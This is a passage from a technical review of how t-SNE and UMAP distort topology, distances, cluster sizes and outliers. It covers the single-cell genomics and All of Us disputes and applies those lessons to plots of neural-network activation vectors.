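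A three-dimensional model of a mammoth, a popular test object, also can't be drawn in two dimensions without some distortion. *Latent Manifold Reconstruction and Representation with Topological and Geometrical Regularization* (2025) found that t-SNE and UMAP tore the mammoth apart until its overall shape was unrecognisable. An autoencoder built to preserve topology kept the overall shape but folded the animal onto itself, so different parts overlapped. According to *Towards a comprehensive evaluation of dimension reduction methods for transcriptomic data visualization*, several popular methods split connected parts of the mammoth into false clusters. Viewers can mentally reassemble the mammoth because they know what one looks like, but they have no known shape to compare with a plot of activation vectors.

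### The Swiss roll

The Swiss roll, a flat rectangular sheet rolled up in three dimensions, is a fairer test because a method that follows the sheet can unroll it into a rectangle without cutting or overlapping it.

In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) scattered 10,000 points over a plane, rolled it up and ran UMAP on it. They tried rolls of different tightness and several values of n_neighbors, but no plot reproduced the original plane. At some values, the plane broke into separate pieces. UMAP also scrambled the order of nearby points, and tighter rolls made this worse.

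UMAP's informed start did not prevent this. Chari and Pachter changed only n_neighbors from its default, so UMAP began from Laplacian eigenmaps, which takes its two coordinates from the two smoothest patterns of variation across the neighbour graph. This is a poor start for a long sheet. On an evenly sampled sheet, the smoothest pattern is a gradual change from one end to the other. If the sheet is more than twice as long as it is wide, the next smoothest is a rise and fall along the same length. The starting positions then form a bent curve with almost no width, and the layout step has to create the width.

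Chari and Pachter did not test whether tuning UMAP's other settings would help, so their grid does not rule out a good UMAP plot of the roll. They argue that tuning needs a criterion, and that someone with real data doesn't know what shape to aim for. The user must then rely on prior knowledge or on what looks right, which conflicts with using the plot to discover structure without assumptions.

Other tests on the Swiss roll gave mixed results:

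- In *Consensus dimension reduction via multi-view learning* (2025), t-SNE and UMAP both unrolled a sheet of 1,000 evenly scattered points but added sub-clusters that the data lack.
- *Understanding and Improving UMAP with Geometric and Topological Priors* (2026) reports that UMAP broke the sheet into several disconnected pieces, each of them largely correct inside. It also collapsed a trefoil knot, which is a closed curve and could have been drawn as a ring.
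- In *Learning Reconstructive Embeddings in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces via the Representer Theorem* (2026), UMAP unrolled the sheet but compressed some regions, especially near the edges.

All three papers propose competing methods, so their authors had little incentive to find the best settings for UMAP. Still, they agree with Chari and Pachter that UMAP can distort even a shape that fits perfectly in the plane. They disagree about whether UMAP breaks the sheet, which suggests that the outcome depends on the sample and the settings.

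Tearing can be measured by comparing trustworthiness and continuity. Trustworthiness falls when dots that are close on the page are far apart in the original space, and continuity falls when neighbours in the original space end up far apart on the page. A plot that tears without overlapping should therefore score high on trustworthiness and lower on continuity. The paper on reconstructive embeddings gives UMAP a trustworthiness of 0.9990 and a continuity of 0.1769 on the Swiss roll. Continuity is lower, as expected, but 0.1769 is hard to believe, because even random placement scores about 0.5 under the usual definition and this plot visibly unrolled the sheet. A clean cut normally lowers such averages only slightly, as with the broken ring, which had a recall of 0.996.

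Combining several plots does not reliably remove false pieces either. The consensus study tested a method that merges UMAP plots into one, and the merged plot had even stronger sub-clusters than the original. Agreement with a clustering algorithm does not reliably rule out false pieces if the algorithm uses the same neighbour graph, as is standard in common single-cell packages. When Chari and Pachter ran such an algorithm on the neighbour graph of the Swiss roll, it also divided the continuous sheet into groups.

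### More neighbours, more attraction

Raising t-SNE's perplexity or UMAP's n_neighbors adds longer links, which can bridge sparse stretches of the data. *Preserving global structure*, a page in the documentation for the t-SNE program openTSNE, describes perplexity as a trade-off in which larger values preserve global structure better and smaller values emphasise local structure. In its example, standard t-SNE placed points of the same colour on opposite sides of the plot, and initialising with PCA improved this.

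The links can also become too long. Suppose a Swiss roll has turns 6.3 units apart and a sheet 90 units long and 21 wide, with 1,000 points spread evenly over it. A point's 15 nearest neighbours on the sheet lie within about 3 units. Its 90 nearest would extend more than 7 units, farther than the next turn of the roll, so some of its links jump to a part of the sheet that is far away along the surface. These links, called shortcuts, pull the turns together and can keep the sheet from unrolling. With 10,000 points, the 90 nearest lie within 2.3 units and the problem disappears. A small sample of a tightly curled shape may therefore have no good number of neighbours, because a number large enough to close the gaps also creates shortcuts.

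Recent methods try to identify the bad links. In *EmbedOR*, Saidi, Hickok and colleagues (2025) score each link by how much the neighbourhoods of its two ends overlap. A link inside a well-connected region scores close to 1, and one that bridges two unconnected neighbourhoods can score as low as -2. They lengthen the low-scoring links, then measure distances along the shortest path through the graph. They report that their plots are much less likely than those of t-SNE or UMAP to fragment continuous, dense regions. The same distances can also show where an existing plot has probably broken such a region.

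Stronger attraction has a similar effect to using more neighbours because it lets a few links hold neighbouring stretches together, as in the line of 20 simulated clouds. Böhm and colleagues found that, in plots of the brain tissue data with strong attraction, a neighbour graph with many more links made the path of development even clearer. Because strong attraction lowers kNN recall, they suggest starting with very strong attraction and gradually reducing it during the run, so that the overall shape forms before the details, but they have not tested this.

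De Bodt and colleagues compared several methods on the same kind of tissue data, at or near their default settings. The first coordinate of Laplacian eigenmaps followed the age of the tissue. PHATE, which preserves distances based on random walks through the neighbour graph, showed the same progression. UMAP and especially t-SNE produced separate clusters. An analyst who saw only the t-SNE plot could conclude that the cells come in distinct types with nothing in between.

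### Broken and unbroken rings of activation vectors

If the weekday vectors appear as an open arc from Monday to Sunday, the model may represent the week as a line with two ends, the ring may be complete in the original space but poorly sampled between Sunday and Monday, or the layout may have broken the ring. Counting the links across the gap shows whether the layout caused it. If few or none join Sunday to Monday, the gap may exist in the original space, or the researcher may have too few sentences about Sunday nights. Collecting more sentences can show which is true. A new run on the weekday vectors alone gives the ring a better starting layout than a run that includes months and colours.

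An unbroken ring in the right order is stronger evidence. It suggests that the vectors carry information about the order of the days, provided the researcher did not try dozens of settings first. If seven islands, one per day, landed around a circle in random order, they would follow the order of the week, in either direction, only once in 360 times. But the ring doesn't show that the days are connected, because seven separate clouds can produce it without any vectors between them. Its shape may even come from the PCA start, since islands without links to each other tend to stay roughly where they began. To show that the neighbour graph itself forms a loop, the researcher would need to find links between each day and the next, including from Sunday back to Monday.

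The plot tends to round out a closed loop in the graph, even if the loop is dented, twisted through many dimensions or much longer on one side than the other in the original space. A broad ring in the plot may also be a torus that UMAP has cut open. For example, vectors that vary with both the day of the week and the hour of the day could form a torus, and dots on the ring's inner edge would then be neighbours of dots on its outer edge in the original space.

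## Distances, sizes and outliers in the plot

t-SNE and UMAP poorly preserve the distances between clusters, the sizes of clusters and the isolation of single points, even when a plot keeps every group whole and every ring closed. A reader who measures them in the plot can be misled about the original space. Part of the error comes from reducing the data to two dimensions and would affect any method that does so.

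### What two dimensions cannot hold

Three equidistant points can be drawn on a page as the corners of an equilateral triangle, but a fourth point can't be placed at the same distance from all three. Any four points in a plane include three that form an angle of at least 90 degrees, and the side opposite that angle is at least √2 times as long as the shorter of the other two. A square therefore keeps the distances between four points as close to equal as possible, and its diagonals are still 1.41 times as long as its sides.

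The error grows with the number of points. Let $d$ be the shortest and $D$ the longest distance between any two of $n$ dots, and draw a disc of diameter $d$ around each dot. The discs do not overlap, so their total area is $n\pi d^2/4$. Together they are at most $D + d$ across, and no shape of that width has a larger area than a disc, $\pi(D+d)^2/4$. It follows that

$$\frac{D}{d} \ge \sqrt{n} - 1$$

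In a square grid of $n$ dots, the largest distance between two dots is $\sqrt{2}(\sqrt{n} - 1)$ times the smallest, so the smallest possible ratio grows as $\sqrt{n}$. For 10,000 dots it lies between 99 and about 140. Feature directions that are nearly at right angles to one another are almost equally far apart, yet any plot of 10,000 of them must place some pair at least 99 times as far apart as another.

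In plots of mouse cells, Chari and Pachter found ratios 4 to 200 times larger than in the higher-dimensional data. They add that PCA does not solve the problem for equidistant points, because for such points it amounts to a random projection and can produce false structure and false outliers.

They also write that keeping the distances among 10,000 cells accurate to within 20% "would require at least 1,842 dimensions". That number is $8 \ln(10{,}000)/0.2^2$, from the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma. But the lemma shows that about 1,842 dimensions are always enough, and a particular dataset may need far fewer. Any 10,000 points, however many coordinates they have, can be linearly projected to about that many dimensions with every distance kept within the margin.

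A random projection to $k$ dimensions, suitably rescaled, typically changes a squared distance by a fraction $\sqrt{2/k}$, the same ratio as for Gaussian noise. With 1,842 dimensions the typical error is 3.3%, and few if any of the 50 million pairs will have an error of 20%, which is six times as large. With two dimensions the typical error is 100%.

Points on a flat sheet need only two dimensions, wherever the sheet lies in the original space. Activation vectors with 768 entries already fit in 768 dimensions without error, so 1,842 is not the minimum they need. But the guarantee cannot improve much for data in general, because Larsen and Nelson proved in 2017 that some datasets need a number of dimensions that grows as fast as the lemma's.

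### Neighbours without distances

A plot could get most distances wrong and still show correctly which points are neighbours. Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025), in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, asked how many dimensions a plot needs to do this. In their definition, a plot preserves a neighbour graph if there is a distance $r$ such that all linked dots are less than $r$ apart and all unlinked dots are at least $\alpha r$ apart. If $\alpha$ is 1, a reader could recover the whole graph by measuring the distances between dots. A smaller $\alpha$ lets some unlinked dots be closer together than some linked ones.

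They prove that for almost all graphs the required number of dimensions grows at least in proportion to $\log n$, even if $\alpha$ is well below 1. With $\alpha = 1$ and ordinary Euclidean distances, it grows in proportion to $n$, and almost all graphs of 10,000 points need more than 600 dimensions.

A typical graph of this kind links each point to about half of the others, which is nothing like a neighbour graph with 15 links per point. But a slightly weaker version of the $\log n$ result holds for almost all graphs in which every point has the same small number of links. The proof idea is easy to follow for a plane with $\alpha = 1$:

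1. In a random graph of 10,000 points with 15 links each, a path of at most five links joins any two points.
2. Each link is shorter than $r$ on the page, so the whole drawing is less than $5r$ wide. At most 64 squares with sides of $0.7r$ cover it.
3. Two dots in the same square are less than $r$ apart, so they must be linked.
4. Each point has only 15 links, so a square holds at most 16 dots. The 64 squares hold at most 1,024 dots, about a tenth of the number required.

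"Almost all" refers to the set of all possible graphs, and the graphs of real data may be among the exceptions. In the ring of 1,000 vectors with 14 links each, a path from one side to the other takes about 70 links, which leaves plenty of room on the page. Snoeck and colleagues note that cycles, paths and fully linked groups all fit in a constant number of dimensions. The theorem therefore does not establish how many neighbours a plot of activation vectors must lose, so a researcher has to measure the plot's recall.

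Clear clusters do not generally remove the problem. Snoeck and colleagues studied random graphs with many links inside groups and fewer between them. The required dimension still grew with $\log n$ unless nearly every pair of points within a group was linked, and for $\alpha$ above 1 it grew even then. This is compatible with theorems showing that t-SNE separates well-separated clusters, because a plot can put every point in the right cluster and still surround it with the wrong neighbours.

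### Gaps between groups

t-SNE adds errors of its own. In the proof of their Corollary 4, Bergam and colleagues also calculate the gap in the best t-SNE plot of two equal groups of identical points, which appear as two dots. If the groups are a distance $s$ apart in the original space, the gap between the two dots is

$$\sqrt{\exp\left(\frac{s^2}{2\sigma^2}\right) - 1}$$

where $\sigma$ is the scale that the perplexity search finds. Doubling $s$ also doubles $\sigma$, so the gap on the page stays the same. It depends only on the perplexity and the size of the groups. For two groups of 20 points, the formula gives these gaps:

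| Perplexity | Share of each point's weight that goes to the other group | Gap in the best plot |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.9% | 10.8 |
| 25 | 7.7% | 3.4 |
| 30 | 16.5% | 2.1 |
| 35 | 28.4% | 1.3 |

Every row uses the same data. Each point has only 19 others in its own group, so a higher perplexity forces more of its weight onto the other group and pulls the two dots together. An analyst could make the gap eight times wider by changing only the perplexity.

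Most groups of activation vectors have many more members than the perplexity. If such groups are also well separated, they share almost no links, and the gap between them in the plot depends mainly on the starting positions and the length of the run. If the run starts from PCA, any information in the plot about distances between unlinked groups comes from PCA rather than from t-SNE.

### The size of an island

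Suppose a dataset contains two groups of 500 points, far apart, and one is an exact copy of the other enlarged ten times. Every point's near neighbours belong to its own group, and a common factor in the distances cancels out of the neighbour weights in both t-SNE and UMAP. The layout step therefore uses the same weights for both groups and tends to draw them at about the same size.

The area of an island tends to grow with the number of points in it, because dots in tight and loose groups end up with similar spacing. If a researcher collects 2,000 sentences containing weekdays and 500 containing colours, the weekday island will probably be larger, even if the weekday vectors vary much less.

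Analysts also compare densities within a single plot, for example by drawing contour lines around the cells from each of two experiments. Chari and Pachter did this for mouse embryo cells that developed inside and outside the womb. They made UMAP plots with n_neighbors set to 5 and 50, and t-SNE plots with perplexity set to the same values. At one setting, some cell populations seemed to exist in only one of the two conditions. At the other, the contours overlapped and those populations no longer looked distinct.

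Jeon and colleagues say that den-SNE and densMAP, variants of t-SNE and UMAP that Narayan, Berger and Cho proposed in 2021, show density better. Both add a term to the loss that rewards a correlation between how widely each point's neighbours are spread in the original space and in the plot. In Jeon and colleagues' comparison on a two-dimensional test dataset, densMAP represented the density of the clusters more faithfully than UMAP.

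densMAP only partly fixes this problem. Its extra term is a correlation, which measures whether two quantities rise and fall together but ignores the size of the differences. densMAP can therefore draw one island much larger than another even if its vectors are only 1% more spread out. In near-equidistant data, all the differences in spread may be that small. The extra term also concerns only the spread around each point, so it does not make the gaps between distant islands meaningful.

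### Isolated dots

Bergam and colleagues measure how far a point stands out by its outlier number. This is the width of the widest empty strip separating the point from all the others, divided by the largest distance between any two of those others, or by 1 if that distance is less than 1. Their Theorem 9 shows that, whatever the data and the perplexity, no point in a finished t-SNE plot has an outlier number above 3.266, apart from a small excess that shrinks to zero as the number of points grows.

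The cap exists because every point keeps a minimum total neighbour weight of $1/2n$, however remote it is. Suppose that the other dots cover a region 50 units wide and that one dot lies 500 units from the nearest of them. Its total attraction weight is at least $0.5/n$. Its total share of the repulsion is at most about

$$\frac{1}{n} \cdot \frac{1 + 50^2}{1 + 500^2} \approx \frac{0.01}{n}$$

The attraction is then about 50 times as strong as the repulsion, so the dot moves towards the others until the two forces balance.

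The theorem still allows t-SNE to draw a dot more than three times the width of the rest of the plot away from everything else, which would be hard to miss. In the experiments, however, t-SNE seldom drew a dot with an outlier number above 0.2, and it sometimes placed outliers in the middle of the other points. PCA roughly preserved the outlier numbers of the data.

The team also tested a dataset of 284,807 financial transactions, 492 of them fraudulent. They drew a sample of 5,050 transactions, including 50 frauds, with 30 numbers for each transaction. The PCA plot kept most of the frauds apart from the ordinary transactions, while t-SNE mixed them together. All 50 frauds counted as outliers in the original space, but this only required an outlier number above zero relative to the ordinary transactions. In 30 dimensions, many ordinary transactions would probably meet that condition too. The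 PCA plot is better evidence that t-SNE lost information present in the data, because it separated most of the frauds.

PCA's sensitivity to outliers can be a drawback. When Bergam and colleagues added 100 outliers to two Gaussian clusters, the outliers dominated the PCA plot, while t-SNE still showed the clusters and absorbed the outliers into them. UMAP also suppressed distant outliers, but it often placed them deep inside a cluster, whereas t-SNE tended to leave them at the edge. On the BBC articles, UMAP's placement could make the topics less distinct.

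Jeon and colleagues nevertheless list finding outliers among the tasks that suit t-SNE and UMAP, based on a user study by Xia and others in which both methods supported this task better than PCA did. The disagreement is partly about what "outlier" means. In the papers that Jeon and colleagues reviewed, analysts typically looked for points whose class label was doubtful, such as a dot with one label among dots with another. A plot that preserves neighbours can reveal such a point, but it can't reliably reveal one that is far from everything, because t-SNE gives that point 30 effective neighbours, as it does every other point. A dot in the middle of the weekday island may therefore stand for an activation vector unlike any other in the dataset, perhaps because of a fault in collecting the data.

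### Why analysts keep measuring the plots

Jeon and colleagues selected 136 of the 312 papers found in a search for visual analytics for their review. Two of the researchers independently classified each paper by method, task and stated reason, then resolved their disagreements. They counted a paper as a full misuse if its method suited none of its tasks and as a partial misuse if it suited only some.

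Most papers used a suitable method to find neighbours, outliers and clusters, but a much smaller share did so for the other four tasks, such as comparing the distances between clusters. Papers misused t-SNE the most times, while UMAP had the highest rate of misuse. The pattern remained when the team left out papers from before 2016 and 2019, the years when widely read online guides to t-SNE and UMAP appeared.

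These counts depend on the team's own table of suitable tasks. If t-SNE is bad at finding outliers, as the fraud data suggest, some of the uses they counted as correct were wrong. Jeon also helped develop UMATO, a competitor to UMAP, and the paper presents UMATO as one of the better alternatives.

Some papers defended their choice with false claims. Several cited the original UMAP paper as evidence that UMAP preserves global structure, or called it faithful without citing anything. One argued that t-SNE is stable because its optimisation is non-convex, but non-convexity makes t-SNE less stable.

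The team then interviewed 12 researchers who use these plots, six from visual analytics and six from other fields such as chemistry and bioinformatics. Several of their answers help to explain the misuse:

- Three used UMAP partly because they expected reviewers to object to anything less familiar. The paper describes t-SNE and UMAP as seeming "immune to criticism".
- Five had followed the advice of colleagues, and two had asked a language model, which suggested t-SNE, UMAP and PCA.
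- Four knew of no methods besides these three, and two of the four could hardly tell the three apart.
- Eight had adjusted the settings by hand to get a plot that was easy to interpret or pleasing to look at, with well-separated clusters. Four said that they did so without understanding what the settings do.

The last habit affects how readers interpret distances. In the example with two groups of 20 points, someone who tried perplexities from 20 to 35 and kept the plot with the clearest separation would choose the one with the gap of 10.8. A reader of the published figure would then mistake the result of that choice for a property of the data.

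Jeon and colleagues also asked eight specialists in these methods why published warnings have had so little effect. Five said that t-SNE and UMAP have well-maintained software, while analysts who want to try another method often cannot find a working program. Two suggested that people are naturally drawn to well-separated clusters. Twenty interviews are too few to establish how common any of these reasons is, but a preference for clear separation would explain why people keep misusing the methods even when they have better instructions.

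The team reluctantly proposes software that chooses the method and settings for a stated task. This would stop analysts from picking the most attractive plot, but it could not produce accurate distances when no two-dimensional plot can show them.

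## The dispute over single-cell plots

t-SNE and UMAP plots have been disputed most strongly in single-cell genomics, the study of gene activity in individual cells. Single-cell RNA sequencing counts the RNA molecules from each gene in each of thousands or even millions of cells. This gives a list of tens of thousands of counts for every cell, and cells of the same type tend to have similar lists. Biologists usually keep only the genes whose counts vary most, take logarithms and reduce the data to a few dozen dimensions with PCA. They then plot the result with t-SNE or UMAP and use the plot to look for cell types, check whether data from two laboratories agree, compare cell populations between conditions and trace how one cell type develops into another.

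### Neighbours, cell types and distances

These uses rely on different properties of the data, and Chari and Pachter tested whether the plots preserve those properties. Their datasets included cultured stem cells, whole mouse embryos and neurons from mouse brains. They used the log-transformed counts of the selected genes as the original space.

For each cell, Chari and Pachter listed the 30 nearest neighbours in the original space and the 30 nearest in the plot, and computed the Jaccard distance between the two lists. This is the share of all the listed cells that appear on only one list, so it is 0 for identical lists and 1 for lists with no cell in common. The average was consistently above 0.7. Two lists of 30 at a distance of 0.7 share about 14 cells, so the kNN recall of these plots was at most about 0.46. PCA caused part of the loss, because reducing the data to 50 dimensions had already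 changed many of the cells' nearest neighbours. But when they compared the plots with the PCA data used as input to t-SNE and UMAP, the average distance was above 0.8, which corresponds to a recall of at most a third.

For each cell type, they also ranked the other types by average distance, once in the original space and once in the plot. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.4 or lower, at least a third below the correlation for the PCA data. In some cases the plot reversed the order.

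In the embryo data, Chari and Pachter found more than 2.5 million small groups in which all the cells were equally far from one another. The distances were short in some groups and long in others, but UMAP scattered both kinds in the same way, so a viewer could not tell a tight group from a loose one.

Each of these groups had three to eight cells, which helps to separate errors caused by the method from errors that are unavoidable in two dimensions. Eight dots can form a regular heptagon with one dot in the middle, so that the longest distance between dots is only 2.25 times the shortest. The limit of two dimensions alone therefore cannot explain the 4- to 200-fold increases in this ratio that Chari and Pachter measured.

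### Do two datasets overlap?

Biologists often merge datasets from different experiments, use software to remove technical differences, and look at a plot to see whether the cells from the two sources overlap. Chari and Pachter measured the overlap directly in data from mouse embryos grown inside and outside the womb, calculating the share of each cell's nearest neighbours that came from the same source. In the original space, the merged cells were well mixed, but the UMAP plot showed them as more separate. After a common rescaling of the same merged data, the original space contained completely unmixed populations, but the plot showed them as well mixed.

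Errors like these can affect which software researchers choose. Two merging programs, MNN and Scanorama, mixed two sets of pancreas cells about equally well in the original space, but in the UMAP plots only MNN appeared to have succeeded. An analyst judging by eye would have rejected Scanorama because of a plotting error. Skipping the PCA step did not solve the problem.

Chari and Pachter also tested UMAP's function for adding new points to an existing plot. They fitted UMAP to real cells and then used it to place uniformly random points, which took on a structure like that of the cells. A new dataset can therefore seem to match an old one because there is nowhere else in the old plot to put it.

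### An elephant made of cells

Chari and Pachter wrote a program called Picasso to show how arbitrary the plots can be. It is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then reconstructs the input from them. Picasso compresses each cell's data to two numbers and fits the resulting dots to any outline the user chooses, such as a flower or an elephant.

Chari and Pachter compared the elephant with ordinary t-SNE and UMAP plots of three datasets. They measured how well the distances between cell types in each plot correlated with those in the original space, and did the same for the spread of each cell type. The elephant scored about as well as t-SNE and UMAP, or better, on both measures. Its advantage on spread is unsurprising because t-SNE and UMAP preserve little of a group's spread.

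Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, replied to this argument alone and left the other tests aside. They reproduced the elephant's scores and found that a two-dimensional PCA plot did best on both measures. They objected that both measures concern distances, which t-SNE and UMAP do not try to preserve, and that biologists often care more about neighbours and groups. To test these, they added four measures:

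- kNN accuracy, which is how often a dot's nearest dots belong to its own cell type
- kNN recall, with $k$ set to 10
- the silhouette score of the cell types in the plot
- adjusted mutual information, which measures how well the clusters that an algorithm finds in the plot agree with the cell types, allowing for chance agreement

| Measure | t-SNE and UMAP | Elephant and two-dimensional PCA |
|---|---|---|
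| kNN accuracy | over 90% | under 62% |
| kNN recall | between 15% and 40% | under 5% |
| Silhouette score | higher by more than 0.3 | |
| Adjusted mutual information | higher by more than 0.25 | |

Different cell types overlapped in the elephant and the PCA plot, while t-SNE and UMAP separated them. The elephant is therefore a worse picture of the cells than a UMAP plot. But Chari and Pachter's result, which Lause and colleagues reproduced, still supports the narrower claim that a UMAP plot is no more reliable than the elephant for comparing the widths of clusters or the distances between them.

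### The right cell type but the wrong neighbours

A plot can have both a recall below 40% and an accuracy above 90%. Suppose a cell type has 1,000 cells and someone shuffles its dots at random among their positions. The island looks the same, and nearly every dot still has neighbours of its own type, but on average only about 1% of a cell's ten nearest neighbours in the original space are still among its ten nearest dots. High accuracy therefore shows that a plot keeps the cell types apart, but is not evidence that it preserves the arrangement within a type.

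t-SNE and UMAP did better than such a shuffle would. With a recall above 15%, they kept some structure inside large cell types. Lause and colleagues conclude that a dot's neighbours tend to come from "a close vicinity" in the original space. Their accuracy scores support this only if "close" means the same cell type. An analyst looking for subtypes within an island needs to know more than that.

Another problem is that all the measures except recall use cell types that earlier researchers had assigned by clustering the gene data. Clustering programs often work from the same neighbour graph as UMAP, so high scores may show only that UMAP preserves the groups in that graph, whether or not they are real cell types. Lause and colleagues acknowledge this, and as a check they simulated cells with known classes, drawing the counts from a negative binomial distribution based on the mouse embryo data.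 t-SNE and UMAP again separated the classes, and the elephant and PCA did not.

The simulation avoids the circularity, but its data contain separate classes by design. It shows that t-SNE and UMAP can display classes that exist, but not whether islands in a plot always correspond to classes. The theorems about t-SNE and clustered data have the same limitation.

Chari and Pachter also tested labels that did not come from clustering. They used stem cells treated with 96 drug combinations, with a DNA barcode recording each cell's treatment. They hid 30% of the labels and predicted each one from the cell's 50 nearest neighbours. Predictions were less accurate in the two-dimensional plots than in higher-dimensional versions of the data, both for drug treatments and for ordinary cell types in other datasets. Lause and colleagues found that kNN accuracy in t-SNE and UMAP plots was similar to or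 higher than in the original space. The teams used different datasets and numbers of neighbours, so both results may be right. A plot may separate broad cell types as well as the original data do but lose the weaker signal of a drug treatment.

The two sides also interpret silhouette scores differently. The cell types had much higher scores in the t-SNE and UMAP plots than in the original space. Lause and colleagues suggest that high-dimensional distances are a poor guide, and that plots might be better if they did not preserve them. In the simulated data, where the classes are known, the plots made a real but faint separation visible. In a new dataset, researchers cannot tell from the score how strong the separation is, as Bergam and colleagues showed with their impostor data.

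### The All of Us plot

In 2024, the dispute spread to human genetics. All of Us is a US research programme that aims to collect health data from at least one million people. Its paper *Genomic data in the All of Us Research Program* (2024) describes 245,388 genomes. One figure contained UMAP plots of the participants, made from PCA data and coloured by self-reported race and ethnicity. The dots formed distinct clusters that seemed to match these categories.

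*‘All of Us’ genetics chart stirs unease over controversial depiction of race* (Kozlov, 2024) reported the reaction to the figure. Ewan Birney of the European Molecular Biology Laboratory warned that many people would take such figures as support for the view that race and ethnicity closely align with genetics. Alexander Bick, a co-author of the All of Us paper, conceded that the figure "fell short of our intended goal" but defended the analysis. Another panel of the figure showed each person's ancestry as a set of continuous proportions.

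Irizarry (2024), in *Biologists, stop putting UMAP plots in your papers*, tested UMAP on a similar but more accessible dataset. He combined Puerto Ricans and African Americans, who have varying amounts of European and West African ancestry, with British, Spanish and Nigerian people. UMAP drew the two American groups as distinct clusters, with a few people from each group in the other's cluster. A PCA plot of the same data showed no clear gap between them. Both groups spread between the European and West African ends, with African Americans on average closer to the West African end.

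Irizarry also ran UMAP on 100 random points from a single Gaussian cloud in three dimensions. It split them into separate groups and gave a different picture for each new sample.

Gouveia, Meeks and colleagues (2025), in *Subcontinental Genetic Diversity in the All of Us Research Program*, then reanalysed data from 230,016 unrelated participants. They argue that PCA suits these data because mixing between populations is a linear process. If half of a person's ancestry comes from population A and half from population B, her expected genetic variants are the average of the two populations' values. Any linear projection therefore places people like her, on average, halfway between A and B. UMAP doesn't guarantee this, and de Bodt and colleagues warn that it may place the child of parents from different continents inside one cluster instead of between two.

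In the PCA plots of Gouveia and colleagues, participants formed gradients that cut across the categories. Those who identified as Hispanic or Latino filled nearly the whole triangle between African, European and Native American ancestry. A smooth spread along two principal components could hide a gap along a third, so the researchers examined five. They also estimated each person's ancestry proportions with a separate program. Hispanic or Latino participants averaged 50% European, 31% Native American and 13% African ancestry, with a standard deviation of roughly 20 percentage points for each.

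Gouveia and colleagues also report that 93.4% of the genetic variance lies within race and ethnicity groups. Clusters could still exist, because small differences at many genetic variants can add up to a clear separation. The many people with intermediate ancestry are stronger evidence that the gaps in the UMAP plot are misleading.

A plot with false gaps can still be informative. De Bodt and colleagues plotted 3,450 genomes from 26 populations. Their t-SNE and UMAP plots grouped people with recent common ancestry, and some of the smallest t-SNE clusters were single families. The first two principal components kept only 5.8% of the variance, and some groups that overlapped in the PCA plot separated along the third component. However, PCA showed how continuously ancestry varies better than t-SNE and UMAP did.

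### Later evaluations

Newer studies disagree partly because they measure different things. In a conference poster, *The specious use of nearest neighbors for evaluating data structure retention*, Herring and Lister (2025) argue that the overlap between neighbour lists is a poor measure of whether a plot preserves structure, and they propose a graph-based measure. By this measure, UMAP and t-SNE preserved the structure of the data well and arbitrary shapes did not. UMAP and PHATE also preserved large-scale trends in cells sampled over time. The abstract gives no numbers, so readers cannot judge the size of the differences.

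Herring and Lister write that Chari and Pachter relied mainly on neighbour overlap. That is true of the neighbour test, but the elephant argument used distances. Neighbour recall was already enough to distinguish the elephant from a UMAP plot, since the elephant scored lower than both t-SNE and UMAP in tests by Lause and colleagues. A different measure is useful for judging how much a recall of 15% matters.

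Sidarta-Oliveira, Domingos and Velloso (2026), in *TopoMetry systematically learns and evaluates the latent geometry of single-cell data*, tested the usual procedure on 68 datasets. For each plot, they built a neighbour graph from the dots, treated it as a set of probabilities for a random walk from cell to cell, and compared these with the probabilities from the original gene data. UMAP run after PCA scored among the lowest. UMAP run directly on the genes did better, and their own method, TopoMetry, scored higher still.

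Their scores use the neighbours in the gene data as the ground truth. Sequencing captures only some of a cell's RNA, so chance affects the counts and can change which cells are neighbours. Filtering out this noise therefore lowers a method's score. Sidarta-Oliveira and colleagues found that PCA kept on average only about 36% of the variance, and conclude that it discards most of the biological signal. But the discarded variance may also include a lot of noise. De Bodt and colleagues describe the PCA step as a way to reduce noise, but warn that discarding a large share of the variance can affect the plot.

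Evidence from outside the gene counts is more informative here. In a dataset of about 68,000 blood cells, TopoMetry found nearly a hundred groups of T cells, a type of immune cell, where the usual procedure showed a few broad clusters. In other datasets, researchers had also sequenced the T cells' receptors, which identify cells descended from the same ancestor. The extra groups matched these families better than the usual clusters did. However, some of the genes that distinguished the new groups in the blood data were receptor genes. If the counts in the other datasets also included such genes, part of the match would arise because the same genes helped define both the groups and the families.

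### What both sides accept

Critics and defenders agree that two-dimensional plots distort distances, and neither side recommends using the plots' coordinates for further calculations. Chari and Pachter showed how such calculations can mislead, using a common method that draws arrows for the direction in which cells are developing. Changing the number of neighbours from 17 to 50 could make arrows point the wrong way or add new paths of development. *Optimal transport analysis of high-dimensional flow cytometry data in immuno-oncology* (2026) cites Chari and Pachter's measurements as a reason not to run clustering algorithms on UMAP coordinates, but recommends UMAP for exploring data.

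The remaining disagreement is about using the plots to explore data. Chari and Pachter argue that someone who explores data with UMAP is also exploring the behaviour of UMAP and cannot separate the two. They recommend computing the quantity of interest directly, such as the mixing of two datasets, and using a two-dimensional plot at most as a simplified illustration after the analysis. Lause and colleagues recommend plots for checking data quality and forming hypotheses, which researchers should then test on the high-dimensional data. Irizarry accepts UMAP for exploration but wants it out of published papers because few readers know how it works.

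De Bodt and colleagues, who include both Kobak and McInnes, also support publishing the plots, as long as researchers explain the plots' limits and report a measure such as recall when a plot matters to the argument. They point out that clustering algorithms attract less criticism, even though replacing each cell's position with a group label arguably distorts the data more. They think this is because a picture is immediate and hard to disbelieve once seen. Jeon and colleagues found in interviews that users habitually tune settings by hand. This gives the critics some support, because the plot that researchers test may already be a selected one.

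### From cells to activation vectors

Researchers can also run Chari and Pachter's neighbour, ranking and mixing tests on activation vectors, because the tests need only lists of numbers. The errors may be larger for activation vectors than for cells. The UMAP plot of Wikipedia paragraphs has a recall of 0.08, about half the lowest value that Lause and colleagues found for t-SNE and UMAP plots of cells.

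The mixing test has a close counterpart in research on neural networks. A researcher might use UMAP to plot activation vectors for English and French sentences and see whether a model represents them in the same region. UMAP could separate vectors that are mixed in the original space or mix vectors that are separate. To avoid this problem, she can compute the share of each vector's neighbours in the original space that come from the same language.

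The elephant also suggests a general check. A researcher who quotes a score for a plot of feature directions can compute the same score for a deliberately arbitrary layout of the same points. If the arbitrary layout does as well, the score is no evidence for the plot.

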